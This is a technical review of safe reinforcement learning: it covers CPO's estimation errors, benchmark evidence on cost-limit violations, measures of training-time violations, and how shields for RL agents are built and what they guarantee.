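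CPO's cost advantages have the same weakness. Each estimate combines the costs observed over the following steps with the critic's forecast of later costs, and a mixing weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the observed costs count. With a weight of 1, the estimate uses observed costs up to the end of the episode, which makes it noisy. With a weight of 0.5, each further step counts about half as much as the one before, so the estimate relies mostly on the critic's forecasts beyond the first few steps.

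Achiam and colleagues found that this weight affected safety for the more complex robots but not for the simplest one. For the complex robots, a weight of 1 led CPO to greatly overestimate the size of the cost gradient and take unsafe steps. They tried weights of 0.5, 0.92 and 1, and chose 0.5, although 0.92 worked nearly as well.

Overestimating the cost gradient is unsafe, probably because it makes corrections look more effective than they are. If the estimated gradient is twice as large as the true one, a step that appears to remove an excess of 4 removes only 2. Noise can also point the gradient in the wrong direction, so that CPO avoids harmless changes and allows dangerous ones.

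A lower weight reduces the noise but makes the advantages depend more on the critic. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared cost critics' predictions for various states with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. They tested both CPO and a Lagrangian method during training and found that the critics consistently and significantly underestimated the true cost in several environments.

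Gao and colleagues attribute the underestimation to choosing actions with low estimated costs. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 2, and the estimate for each is independently 1 or 3 with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 1 in three cases out of four, so it averages 1.5. An algorithm that always picks the action with the lower estimate therefore underestimates the cost on average.

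This explanation fits CPO less well than some other algorithms, because CPO's critic learns from the costs of the policy that ran instead of taking a minimum over actions. Gao and colleagues extend the argument to such critics, but they assume that the critic already underestimates the cost of a policy chosen using the true values. Their measurement shows that underestimation occurs, but its cause is less certain, since a critic could also underestimate costs that rise faster than it can learn.

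Underestimating future cost does not necessarily make CPO less safe. CPO measures the current policy's total cost from observed episodes and uses the critic only to compare actions. If the critic's forecasts were too low by the same amount in every state, the errors would cancel in that comparison. The risk comes from underestimating more in dangerous states. In the workshop example, turning into the forbidden area raised the expected future cost from 2 to 5, an advantage of 3. If the critic correctly forecasts 2 before the turn but only 3 after it, the estimated advantage is 1.

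The curves Gao and colleagues published show the overall gap between forecast and true cost, so they don't show how much the advantages were distorted. Another of their experiments does suggest that the unevenness of the errors matters more than their average. When they added a constant to the critic's estimates, adding 5 led to more frequent violations than adding 3.

The paper's own remedy, an algorithm called MICE, stores recently visited unsafe states and adds cost to any state that resembles them. It adjusts the added cost according to the critic's measured error. In tests, MICE's cost estimates came close to the true costs, and constraint violations fell significantly.

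Better forecasts probably explain only part of this improvement. MICE applies the limit to the true cost plus the added cost, so it also has a safety margin, much like CPO's cost shaping. The theorem for MICE subtracts the expected added cost from the limit but keeps CPO's slack and still assumes exact advantages. It therefore accounts for the margin but not the critic errors that motivated the method.

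*Embedding Safety into RL* tests the effect of estimation errors in a more controlled way. It adds random noise of varying strength to the cost value estimates while C-TRPO trains a four-legged robot to run below a speed limit. Cost regret, the total amount by which policies exceeded the limit during training, rose with the noise. The final reward fell only slightly at a noise level of 0.5, so someone looking only at the reward could easily miss that the cost estimates had become unreliable.

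This experiment supports a causal link because only the noise changed. But it tests only one task and an algorithm that differs from CPO. Random noise is also easier to average out than the errors of a critic that always underestimates the danger of the same states.

### What nobody has counted

These measurements show that the premises about exact estimates fail, sometimes badly, but not how often an update fails to meet the conditions of Proposition 2. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states that trust-region methods "often produce infeasible policies" during training, and attributes this to poor starting policies and approximation errors. But infeasible policies are only indirect evidence of such failures, because the theorem allows some constraint violation even when every premise holds.

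Counting recovery steps, failed line searches and updates that exceed the KL limit would give a more direct answer, but none of the studies discussed here reports these frequencies. The data should be easy to obtain, since OmniSafe records the type of step, the number of line-search attempts and the KL divergence at every update. Its line search rejects any step whose measured KL divergence exceeds δ, so any overshoot in OmniSafe would have to come from the difference between the sampled states and the theorem's state distribution.

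Such a count would still miss updates that pass the line search because the batch was misleading. Detecting them requires running each new policy for many extra episodes and comparing its cost with the prediction. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 episodes per policy to test their critics. With the standard deviation of 30 assumed earlier, that many episodes would measure the true cost with a standard error of about 1.

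## How often benchmark runs stay within the cost limit

Benchmark experiments test the per-update claim by running an algorithm and recording the cost of its policies. The results for CPO conflict. Its cost settled close to the limit in every task in 2017 but ended above the limit in almost every task in 2019. Most published figures give the cost at the end of training or averaged over training, so they do not show how many updates broke the limit.

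### The 2017 curves

Achiam and colleagues trained a simple point robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid on the circle task in simulation, and the first two on the apple-gathering task as well. The cost limits on the circle task were 5 for the point robot and 10 for the other two. On the gathering task, they were 0.1 for the point robot and 0.2 for the four-legged robot. They did five training runs per task with the point robot and ten with each of the others, changing only the random seed between runs.

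In all five combinations, CPO's average cost moved almost straight to the limit and stayed near it, matching it almost exactly with the point robot. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit, but its cost strayed from the limit during training. Both methods used the same trust-region steps, which made the comparison fair in that respect, but Achiam and colleagues tried only two learning rates for the primal-dual method's penalty weight. They also tried starting that weight at 1,000 for the point robot, which kept the cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward.

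These curves are good evidence that CPO can move the average cost towards a target. They are weaker evidence about individual policies, because each curve averages over seeds. If five runs have a cost of 5 and five have a cost of 15, the curve shows an average of 10, which meets a limit of 10 even though half the policies violate it.

In four of the five combinations, the curves also show the shaped cost, which includes an added safety margin, instead of the true cost. Only the gathering task with the point robot, whose episodes were too short for shaping, shows the true cost. When the shaped cost is at the limit, the true cost is at or below it, but this is partly due to the margin and not only to CPO's update. The separate test without shaping, in which CPO nearly met the true limit, is therefore more relevant to how well the update itself satisfies the constraint.

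Achiam and colleagues did not count violations in either test. Ray and colleagues later observed that researchers in early papers compared cost curves by eye and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes.

### The contrary result in Safety Gym

Two years later, Ray, Achiam and colleagues tested CPO again on their Safety Gym benchmark. They built 18 constrained environments by combining three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo), three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. The layout changed at the start of every episode, so a robot could not memorize a safe route. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, the cost limit was 25, and each algorithm had three runs per environment.

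To combine results from different environments, Ray and colleagues divided each algorithm's excess over the limit by that of PPO, which ignored the cost entirely:

normalized violation = max(0, J_C − 25) / (J_C of PPO − 25).

A value of 0 means the final policy met the limit, and a value of 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. The reward and the average cost over training were also divided by PPO's values.

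| Algorithm | Reward | Violation at the end | Average cost over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.27 |

TRPO, the unconstrained algorithm that CPO extends, exceeded the cost limit. CPO removed only about half of that excess, while the two Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. The Lagrangian methods also had much lower costs over the whole of training, where CPO was supposed to have the advantage.

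Doggo accounts for a large part of CPO's poor score. CPO's normalized violation was 1.065 with Doggo, slightly worse than PPO's, compared with 0.353 with the point robot and 0.361 with the car. The Lagrangian methods' success with Doggo is also less impressive because they obtained at most 5% of PPO's reward, and a robot that hardly moves can easily avoid hazards.

Even without Doggo, CPO's violations were at least six times as large as those of the Lagrangian methods. With the point and car robots, the Lagrangian methods had violations of at most 0.054 and earned between 35% and 57% of PPO's reward.

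Normalized scores can mislead in comparisons between environments because they are divided by PPO's excess cost, and PPO incurs far more cost when hazards are dense. An excess of 20 scores 0.5 if PPO's excess is 40, but only 0.1 if PPO's excess is 200. CPO scored 0.757 with few hazards and 0.428 with many, but the lower score may not mean that it coped better with the harder layouts.

### Why the two results differ

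Ray and colleagues say their finding "contradicts" the 2017 result. They attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. They did not measure those errors, and the two studies differed in several other ways.

One change was that the Safety Gym experiments dropped the learned failure predictor that had supplied the shaped cost in 2017. CPO therefore had no safety margin there, and it lost a warning signal, because the predictor had spread a sudden cost over the steps before it.

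Safety Gym batches also held far fewer episodes than most of the 2017 batches. In 2017, CPO followed the limit almost exactly in two tasks, both with the point robot. A batch held about 3,300 episodes when the robot gathered apples and at least 770 when it ran in a circle. Batches for the four-legged robot held about 200 episodes, and those for the humanoid held 50. In Safety Gym, a batch held 30 episodes for the point and car robots and 60 for Doggo. If costs vary as much between episodes in both batches, the measured cost is about five times noisier with 30 episodes than with 770.

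Noise alone can't explain the score of 0.593, though. If a policy's true cost were exactly at the limit, noise would scatter its measured costs on both sides. If the measured cost has a standard error of 5.5, as in the earlier example with 30 episodes, and PPO exceeds the limit by 50, that policy would get an average normalized violation of about 0.04. The Lagrangian methods' scores are roughly that size and may be mostly noise, but 0.593 is far larger.

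Approximation error is not a complete explanation either, because Lagrangian methods also learn from sampled costs and imperfect critics. The difference probably depends on how each algorithm responds when an error persists. If every update leaves the true cost 10 higher than predicted, CPO targets the limit of 25 but ends at 35. At the next update it measures 35, plans a reduction of 10, and ends at 35 again. It calculates the weight on cost from scratch each time, so earlier shortfalls don't change later corrections. A Lagrangian method keeps raising its penalty while the measured cost is above 25, until the penalty is large enough to offset the error. Because the penalty carries over between updates, Lagrangian methods react slowly but can correct a constant bias.

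Tuning is another confound. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that the results do not show the best that any of them could do, so a better-tuned CPO might have done better. They probably did not neglect CPO, though, since its lead author was one of them.

The 2019 study is strong evidence that CPO without a safety margin does not reliably stay within its cost limit in randomized tasks with long episodes. It can't show how much of the failure comes from the update itself. Rerunning CPO in the same environments with the failure predictor restored or with larger batches would help separate the causes.

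### What each metric hides

Normalized violation describes only the policies at the end of training, and a per-update claim is about all of them. Researchers have proposed several measures for the rest of training, each of which ignores something important. The following invented runs have ten updates and a cost limit of 25:

| Run | Costs of its policies | Final cost | Average cost | Regret | Share over the limit | Longest stretch over the limit |
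|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 26 every time | 26 | 26 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Spike | 20, except for one of 120 | 20 | 30 | 95 | 10% | 1 |
| Alternating | 45, 5, 45, 5 and so on | 5 | 25 | 100 | 50% | 1 |
| Late | 45 five times, then 5 five times | 5 | 25 | 100 | 50% | 5 |

Only the steady run fails on final cost, though it never exceeded the limit by more than 1. Final cost is the right measure for a policy trained in simulation and deployed afterwards, but it does not account for harm during training.

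**Cost rate** is the average cost per step over all of training, so it corresponds to the average cost in the table. Ray and colleagues prefer it because it counts every unsafe event, including those within the limit, but they concede that it doesn't show large swings in cost. In a long run, the average can also hide high costs early in training.

**Cost regret**, which *Embedding Safety into RL* uses, adds up only the excesses:

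regret = Σ_k max(0, J_C(π_k) − d).

A safe update cannot offset an unsafe one when runs are measured by regret, so the alternating run no longer looks acceptable. But regret counts one excess of 95 about the same as 95 excesses of 1. It also excludes costs below the limit, so a run that stays at 25 and a run that stays at 0 both have zero regret. Some tasks begin with an unsafe policy, so the algorithm accumulates regret before it can correct anything.

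**Violation frequency** is the measure closest to the share of updates that break the limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) defines it as the fraction of training epochs in which the average episode cost exceeds the limit. An epoch is one round of data collection and updating. The measure ignores the size of each violation, so the steady run ranks last even though it has the least regret. It also leaves out the first 30% of training, when the robot is learning its basic behaviour and staying within the limit at every update is hardest.

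Belouadah and colleagues also measure how long violations last. Their "time to safety" is the number of epochs between the start of a violation and the return to the limit. The alternating run and the late run have different times to safety, though their scores are identical on every other measure in the table. With 20,000 steps per epoch, a time to safety of 5 means the robot collects 100,000 steps of data with policies over the limit.

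None of these measures shows how unsafe steps are distributed within an episode. A robot that takes 25 steps to cross one hazard has the same cost as one that spends a single step in each of 25 hazards. If the hazard is a hot surface or deep water, the unbroken stretch is far more dangerous. Recording the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps would distinguish the two, though it would miss a robot that makes many brief contacts.

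Proposition 2 limits how far any single policy can exceed d, so the natural test of it is the largest excess during training. That would be 1 for the steady run, 95 for the run with the spike and 20 for the other two. Even this test would seldom contradict the proposition, because the slack in its bound is usually large and the benchmarks measure undiscounted costs. Violations in benchmarks are therefore evidence against the practical claim that CPO stays near its limit, not against the proposition.

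Noise in the measured cost also affects all of these measures. Suppose each epoch has 20 episodes, whose costs have a standard deviation of 30 as before. A run whose true cost stayed exactly at the limit of 25 for 500 epochs would never violate it, yet about half of its epochs would count as violations and its measured regret would be about 1,300. Algorithms that settle close to the limit therefore score worse on these measures than algorithms that stay well below it, even if neither produces an infeasible policy.

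### Newer algorithms and CPO

*Embedding Safety into RL* makes the most direct comparison with CPO during training. It tests C-TRPO, whose trust region includes a penalty for approaching the cost limit, against nine other algorithms on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a more recent benchmark suite. Four are navigation tasks with unsafe areas, and four are locomotion tasks in which a robot earns reward for distance and incurs costs for moving too fast. Each algorithm trained for ten million steps with five seeds per task.

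At the end of training, C-TRPO's overall cost was below the limit and CPO's was above it. C-TRPO also had notably less regret than the other algorithms with high rewards. The Lagrangian version of TRPO met the limit at the end too, but its oscillation around the limit gave it more regret than the other methods that met it. This qualifies the Safety Gym result, in which the Lagrangian methods did well on final violation and cost rate, because neither measure penalizes oscillation.

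P3O, which subtracts a fixed penalty for violations from the objective, was the safest algorithm during training. It had less regret than C-TRPO but also less reward, since it stayed far below the limit. PCPO, the projection method, had about as much regret as C-TRPO and was more conservative.

C-TRPO's modified trust region reduces regret even without hysteresis, the algorithm's stricter rule for ending recovery. *Embedding Safety into RL* tests C-TRPO and CPO with and without hysteresis, and C-TRPO without it had less regret than CPO with it.

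C-TRPO still had nonzero regret, although the paper's abstract claims that the method guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training. Violations became less frequent in most environments as training went on, which suggests that the early updates, which violation frequency leaves out, are the riskiest.

The published averages are also more favorable than they appear because they are interquartile means, which discard the highest and lowest quarters of the scores before averaging. With eight tasks and five seeds there are 40 runs, so the regret figure leaves out the ten runs with the most regret. This is sensible for comparing typical reward, because one lucky run cannot distort the result, but the discarded runs may matter most for safety.

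Averaging over tasks can hide failures too, as a later test shows. Belouadah and colleagues trained CSPO, their own Lagrangian method, and eleven competitors on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25 and five seeds. Their final costs are interquartile means over the last 100 of 500 epochs. For seven of the tasks they were:

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 19.6 | 18.0 | 24.3 |
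| Humanoid, speed limit | 18.3 | 15.9 | 25.5 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 28.1 | 23.2 | 22.6 |
| Point robot, goal | 26.9 | 24.8 | 22.0 |
| Point robot, button | 25.0 | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| Car, goal | 27.4 | 28.3 | 26.8 |
| Car, button | 33.3 | 34.8 | 25.8 |

C-TRPO exceeded the limit in three of the four navigation tasks, each time by more than the 95% confidence interval. Its costs on the other two locomotion tasks were 15.3 and 16.5. Its average cost over all nine tasks was 22.9, so it would appear safe in a summary that reported only the average.

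CPO exceeded the limit in four of the seven tasks, though for the hopper the excess was within the confidence interval. The cost exceeded the limit by more than an eighth only in the button task with the car. CPO looks much better here than in Safety Gym, but the tasks, settings and code all differ, and staying under a speed limit seems easier than avoiding scattered hazards.

Belouadah and colleagues ran their experiments in OmniSafe, whose CPO code appears to contain a mismatch of units and a sign error. If they used the version with these errors, CPO's average cost could end up near the limit largely for reasons other than the constrained update. The CPO column is therefore better evidence about how a popular implementation behaves than about the algorithm in the 2017 paper.

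### How many epochs exceed the limit

Belouadah and colleagues also provide the closest thing to a count of unsafe updates, a table of violation counts, but it covers six Lagrangian and other first-order methods and omits both CPO and C-TRPO. The table still shows that a run's final cost is a poor guide to violations in earlier epochs.

On the goal task with the point robot, PPO-Lagrangian finished with an average cost of 22, within the limit, but had about 112 violations per run. Each violation must be a single epoch, because continuous periods above the limit lasted about 7 epochs on average, and 112 such periods would not fit into 500 epochs of training. If the count covers the 350 epochs after the first 30% of training, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in about 32% of those epochs on this task and 61% on the button task with the car.

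CSPO, which was designed to recover quickly, did better on most navigation tasks, but its results also varied widely. By the same calculation, it exceeded the limit in about 4% of epochs with the hopper and 35% with the ant. Its final cost with the ant was 24.5, which counts as a success by the usual standard.

Some of these violations are surely noise, because a method that targets a cost just below 25 will often have a measured cost slightly above it. That noise also makes the costs of individual policies too uncertain to support a claim about each one. Whether or not the violations are noise, a run can finish below the limit after exceeding it in a third of the preceding epochs.

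These data are not enough to calculate a comparable figure for CPO. Its average costs in the table are close to the limit in several tasks and above it in others, so frequent violations would not be surprising. The actual share of violations depends on how much the cost varied from epoch to epoch, which the averages do not show.

Tangri and Calliess limit the probability of a high cost return, so a violation in their work means exceeding that probability limit. They report that their algorithm, Canary, was the only method that reliably met the limit during training in all three environments they tested. Their theorem is far too loose to explain this result. A more plausible reason is the safety margin built into Cantelli's inequality. As they point out, a policy that passes Canary's test only because of an estimation error may still meet the real limit.

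The probability that an episode exceeds the cost limit does not show by how much it does so. If 2% of episodes exceed a limit of 25, they might all reach 26 or all reach 1,000.

When the cost limit is zero, violation frequency is almost meaningless, because every policy that SB-TRPO produces may violate the limit even as the danger becomes negligible. SB-TRPO's benchmark results also do not test whether each update satisfies the constraint, since Wagner and colleagues did not address safety during training.

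### No training on physical robots

The CPO, Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium experiments all took place in simulation. Mestres and colleagues used real robots only after training had ended. So none of these studies tested whether a trust-region method keeps a physical robot within a cost limit during training.

The benchmark settings would be hard to transfer to hardware. At 20 steps per second, ten million steps take almost six days, and the 100 million steps that Doggo needed in Safety Gym take about 58 days. The cost limits are also loose by real-world standards. A robot that never exceeds the limit of 25 per 1,000 steps during training can still spend 250,000 of its ten million steps in unsafe states.

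More accurate updates would not remove this problem entirely. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms which discard old data and have no model of the world must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. CPO is one such algorithm. If its policies became so safe that a whole batch contained no costs, the batch would provide almost no information about what is unsafe, and the next update could move the policy back towards unsafe behavior. Ray and colleagues therefore considered methods with a memory or a model of the environment especially promising.

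## What shields guarantee at each step, and on what assumptions

A shield can block dangerous actions from the first step of training, before the learner has had any accidents. Its guarantee depends on where its model of the danger comes from. In the standard design, a person supplies that model in advance. Later designs allow a small risk or estimate the danger from data, and their guarantees are weaker.

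### Building a shield by solving a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard design and illustrated it with a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learner controls the inflow valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The designer writes these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. The method handles safety rules, such as "the tank never overflows", whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps. "The tank is eventually full" doesn't qualify, because a tank that has stayed half empty for a year might still fill up. A program turns the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that records what matters for them, such as how long ago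 the valve changed. The automaton enters an error state when a rule is violated.

The designer also provides an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment. In the tank's abstraction, up to 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open. The abstraction needs no probabilities and leaves out energy use, which the learner has to discover. But it must include everything the real tank can do.

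The program then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game. At each turn, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the system picks an action. The system loses if it reaches the error state. The program solves the game by removing the losing states, then repeatedly removing every state from which the environment can force the system into a removed state, until there are no more to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the system can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that stay in this region.

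The tank's game has 602 states, and its solution accounts for future water levels. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in and none flow out. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The tank can lose 3 litres during three seconds with the valve closed, so when the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

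A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe, so it also works with a policy that has finished training. When the shield replaces an action, the learner can either penalize the original action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. In both cases the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the post-posed shield has to stay on after training.

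### Why the learner's quality does not matter

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the environment fits the abstraction, no trajectory of the shielded learner breaks the rules, and the shield always has an action to allow. The system starts in the winning region, where every state has at least one action that keeps the system inside, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only such actions, so at each step the system stays in the region, which contains no violations.

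The guarantee does not depend on how the learner picks among the allowed actions, so it applies equally to an untrained network, a fully trained one, and one trained on the wrong reward.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a later violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction and the observations so far. The real environment may not behave that way, so a shield built from a coarse abstraction can block harmless actions.

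### What has to be true

The abstraction must cover everything the environment can do. If the workshop floor is more slippery than the model allows, the robot may need more room to stop than the shield leaves it. An observation that contradicts the abstraction counts as a win for the system in the game, because the system only has to perform well in environments that fit the model. In the tank example, every such observation leads to a single "paradise" state where all actions count as safe, so the shield stops restricting the valve after the first one. A designer could instead use that state to trigger an emergency routine.

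The theorem ensures that a safe action is always available only if the system also starts in the winning region, and some tasks have no winning region. For example, if up to 40 litres per second could flow into the tank, three seconds with the valve open could overfill it from any level, while never opening the valve could let it run dry, so no shield could guarantee both rules.

Finally, the shield needs accurate information about the current state. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a learner played the Atari game Seaquest from screen images, while the shield received the submarine's depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. On a real submarine, the shield would have to rely on sensors, and a wrong depth reading could lead it to allow a dangerous action.

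The computation can also become too large. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, note that it grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions. With 20 possible values per dimension, two dimensions give 400 combinations and six give 64 million. For deterministic tasks, they avoid both the game and the model by having the designer list unsafe actions directly. They call the resulting shield correct by definition, but they allow the list to be incomplete, and the shield can't block an unlisted dangerous action.

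### Experiments with exact models

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two small grid worlds, a simulated car, Seaquest and the water tank. In a 9 × 9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. A 15 × 9 grid had a moving opponent to avoid instead. The car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall, and the submarine in Seaquest had to surface before its oxygen ran out. Each shield for the grids, the car and the tank took at most two seconds to compute.

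The shielded learners broke no rules in the grids, the car task or Seaquest, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielding left the Seaquest score unchanged but sped up learning in most of the other tasks. One likely reason for the faster learning is that the learner can learn about several actions from a single correction.

In the larger grid, the learner found the best path only when it ranked three actions for the shield to choose from and received no penalty for rejected ones. With a single proposed action, or with penalties, it settled on a path with lower reward.

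These experiments support the claim that shielding need not reduce reward. They provide little evidence about safety under realistic conditions, because the shields for both grids used exact models and no test used an incorrect one.

### When some risk is unavoidable

The standard shield cannot guarantee safety if every route has a tiny chance of an accident. Even where a safe route exists, the shield may block almost everything else. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) found that the standard shield allowed only 16% of the choices of an agent trained purely for reward in a simulated drone-delivery task with 87,000 states.

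*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced a more permissive design, the δ-shield, and tested it on Pac-Man. The shield blocks an action only if the ratio of the action's risk to the lowest risk available in that state is too high. Both risks are calculated on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards.

That assumption lets risk build up. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions and then faces an unavoidable 10% chance of an accident. At each decision, it can take a shortcut that carries its own 10% chance of an accident. If the robot acts safely afterwards, one shortcut raises the total risk from 10% to 19%. A δ-shield that accepts up to twice the lowest risk therefore allows the shortcut every time, but a robot that takes all ten has a 69% chance of an accident. In Heck and colleagues' power-management task, a variant of the δ-shield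 blocked nothing, leaving a risk of 47.9% where the limit was 1%.

Heck and colleagues also prove that for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield of this general type can both keep every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a conveyor sends the robot to the east or west bay with equal probability. Each bay has a safe route and one that is certain to cross the forbidden area, and the limit is a 50% chance of crossing. A policy that crosses in only one bay is within the limit, but a policy that crosses in both is not. If the robot arrives in the east bay and chooses to cross, the shield has no record of whether the robot would also have crossed in the west.

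Heck and colleagues' own shields prevent such conflicts by permitting the crossing in only one of the bays. One version starts with only the safest actions and adds others between episodes, checking each time that the riskiest policy it allows stays within the risk limit. In the 87,000-state drone task, with a 20% limit, this shield allowed 73% of the agent's choices and kept the risk at 19.7%. The method requires full knowledge of the transition probabilities.

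### Giving the agent a budget of risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, resolve the two-bay conflict by making the agent commit itself before the conveyor moves. They add a number between 0 and 1 to the state, called the safety level, which acts as a budget for the risk still allowed. It starts at the limit p. With each action, the agent assigns a level to every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

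- The average of the next levels, weighted by the probability of each state, cannot exceed the current level.
- No state can receive a level below β(s), the lowest achievable chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from s.

In the two-bay example, the agent could assign a level of 1 to the east bay and 0 to the west. The average is 0.5, so the shield would let it cross only in the east.

These conditions imply that the chance of reaching an unsafe state is at most p. The level never rises on average, so its expected value stays at or below p. An unsafe state has β = 1, so the robot can only enter it with a level of 1. If the robot entered unsafe states with a probability above p, the average level would exceed p. As with the 2017 shield, the proof does not depend on how well the agent has learned.

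The bound requires a finite problem with known safety dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities that affect safety. The values of β used by the shield must also never be too low. Ordinary value iteration, the usual way to compute such probabilities, approaches them from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that also gives upper bounds. They acknowledge that known dynamics are a strong assumption. If the designers have to learn β by exploring, accidents can happen in the process.

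The limit applies to each episode separately, so it still permits accidents over a whole training run. The last column of this table shows the average number permitted if every episode runs to full length:

| Task | States | Steps per episode | Limit per episode | Training steps | Permitted accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 0.1% | 25,000 | 0.6 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | 81 | 100 | 5% | 25,000 | 12.5 |
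| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 250 | 5% | 100,000 | 20 |
| Bridge crossing, each version | 400 | 600 | 1% | 200,000 | 3.3 |
| Pac-Man | over 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 500,000 | 5 |

A probabilistic shield can allow occasional violations without breaking its guarantee. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a few violations by a shielded agent crossing slippery ground beside lava, with safety thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Without a shield, the agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training.

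Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained PPO with their shield on all the tasks in the table, and the shielded agent met the safety limit throughout. It reached nearly the highest possible reward in the colour-bomb and bridge tasks. It learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO in most tasks and much more slowly in bridge crossing, where unshielded PPO immediately learned the dangerous direct route and the shielded agent had to find a safer one. Even so, the shielded agent needed at most 100,000 steps in any task.

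The shielded agent also earned much more reward than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The comparison favours the shielded agent because its shield received the true safety dynamics, while the other two had to learn from experience. The CPO code also came from OmniSafe, whose current version appears to contain errors.

### Estimating the model from data

A designer can estimate unknown probabilities from samples, but a small sample may miss a rare danger, making its estimated risk zero. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests the 2025 shield with such estimates and finds that it often fails to meet the required safety level when the number of samples is small or moderate.

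The paper's solution is to calculate a confidence interval for each probability and build the shield for the worst case within all the intervals. With 95% confidence, the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, and the limit then holds for every policy the shield allows. The remaining 5% is a different kind of risk from p, because if the intervals miss the true probabilities, the shield itself may be wrong throughout training.

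Narrow intervals take a lot of data. Suppose a task has 6,400 possible transitions and the overall confidence is 95%. If an action never leads into lava in 1,000 trials, the interval for that outcome still extends to about 1.2%, which by itself exceeds a limit of 1%. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the limit. In the tasks where a shield existed, the robust version kept to the limit but earned less reward until it had more data. But each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, and a policy that fails 5% of the time has a 46% chance of completing all 15 without a failure.

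Sampling also can't prove that an outcome is impossible. The method therefore requires advance information about which transitions can occur, or the smallest probability any of them can have. It also requires samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. In the experiments, these samples came from a simulator.

### Shielding with a learned critic

Other shields replace the model with a learned estimate of danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) notes that an existing model-free design typically looks only one or a few steps ahead, which is too short for a fast car that must brake long before a cliff edge. The paper's method learns to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely, and it made training considerably safer in simulated navigation. But the protection depends on how accurate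 the estimate is. *RECREG* (2026), which also uses learned safety critics, limits the guarantee for its deep-learning version to cases where the learned model is correctly calibrated.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, calculate how much errors in a backup critic can raise the agent's expected cost. Their algorithm, ProSh, gives the agent a budget x for its expected future cost. The backup critic, Q_b, estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action, and a backup policy tries to choose the action with the lowest estimate.

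The agent requests a share of the budget for each action it might take, and the shield raises any request below Q_b to Q_b. If the average request exceeds the budget, the shield shifts some probability to the backup action. For example, if the budget is 2, the average request is 5 and the backup action costs 1, then ignoring discounting, the backup action gets 75% of the probability, which brings the average to 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2. If even the lowest estimated cost exceeds the budget, the agent must take the backup action.

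The shield therefore restricts only the probabilities of actions, so the agent in the example still has a 25% chance of taking one of its own, riskier choices. This is intentional, because a cost limit of 0.5 allows the agent to choose with equal probability between an action with cost 1 and one with cost 0, whereas a standard shield would always block the action with cost 1.

For an initial budget of x₀, Theorem 1 states that the expected discounted cost is at most

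x₀ + 2Δ_b / (1 − γ_c),

where γ_c is the discount factor for cost and Δ_b is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. The initial budget must at least cover the lowest estimated cost. The paper prints slightly different versions of the formula elsewhere, but the excess always grows in proportion to Δ_b. The bound needs no model and holds for any shielded policy, however poorly trained.

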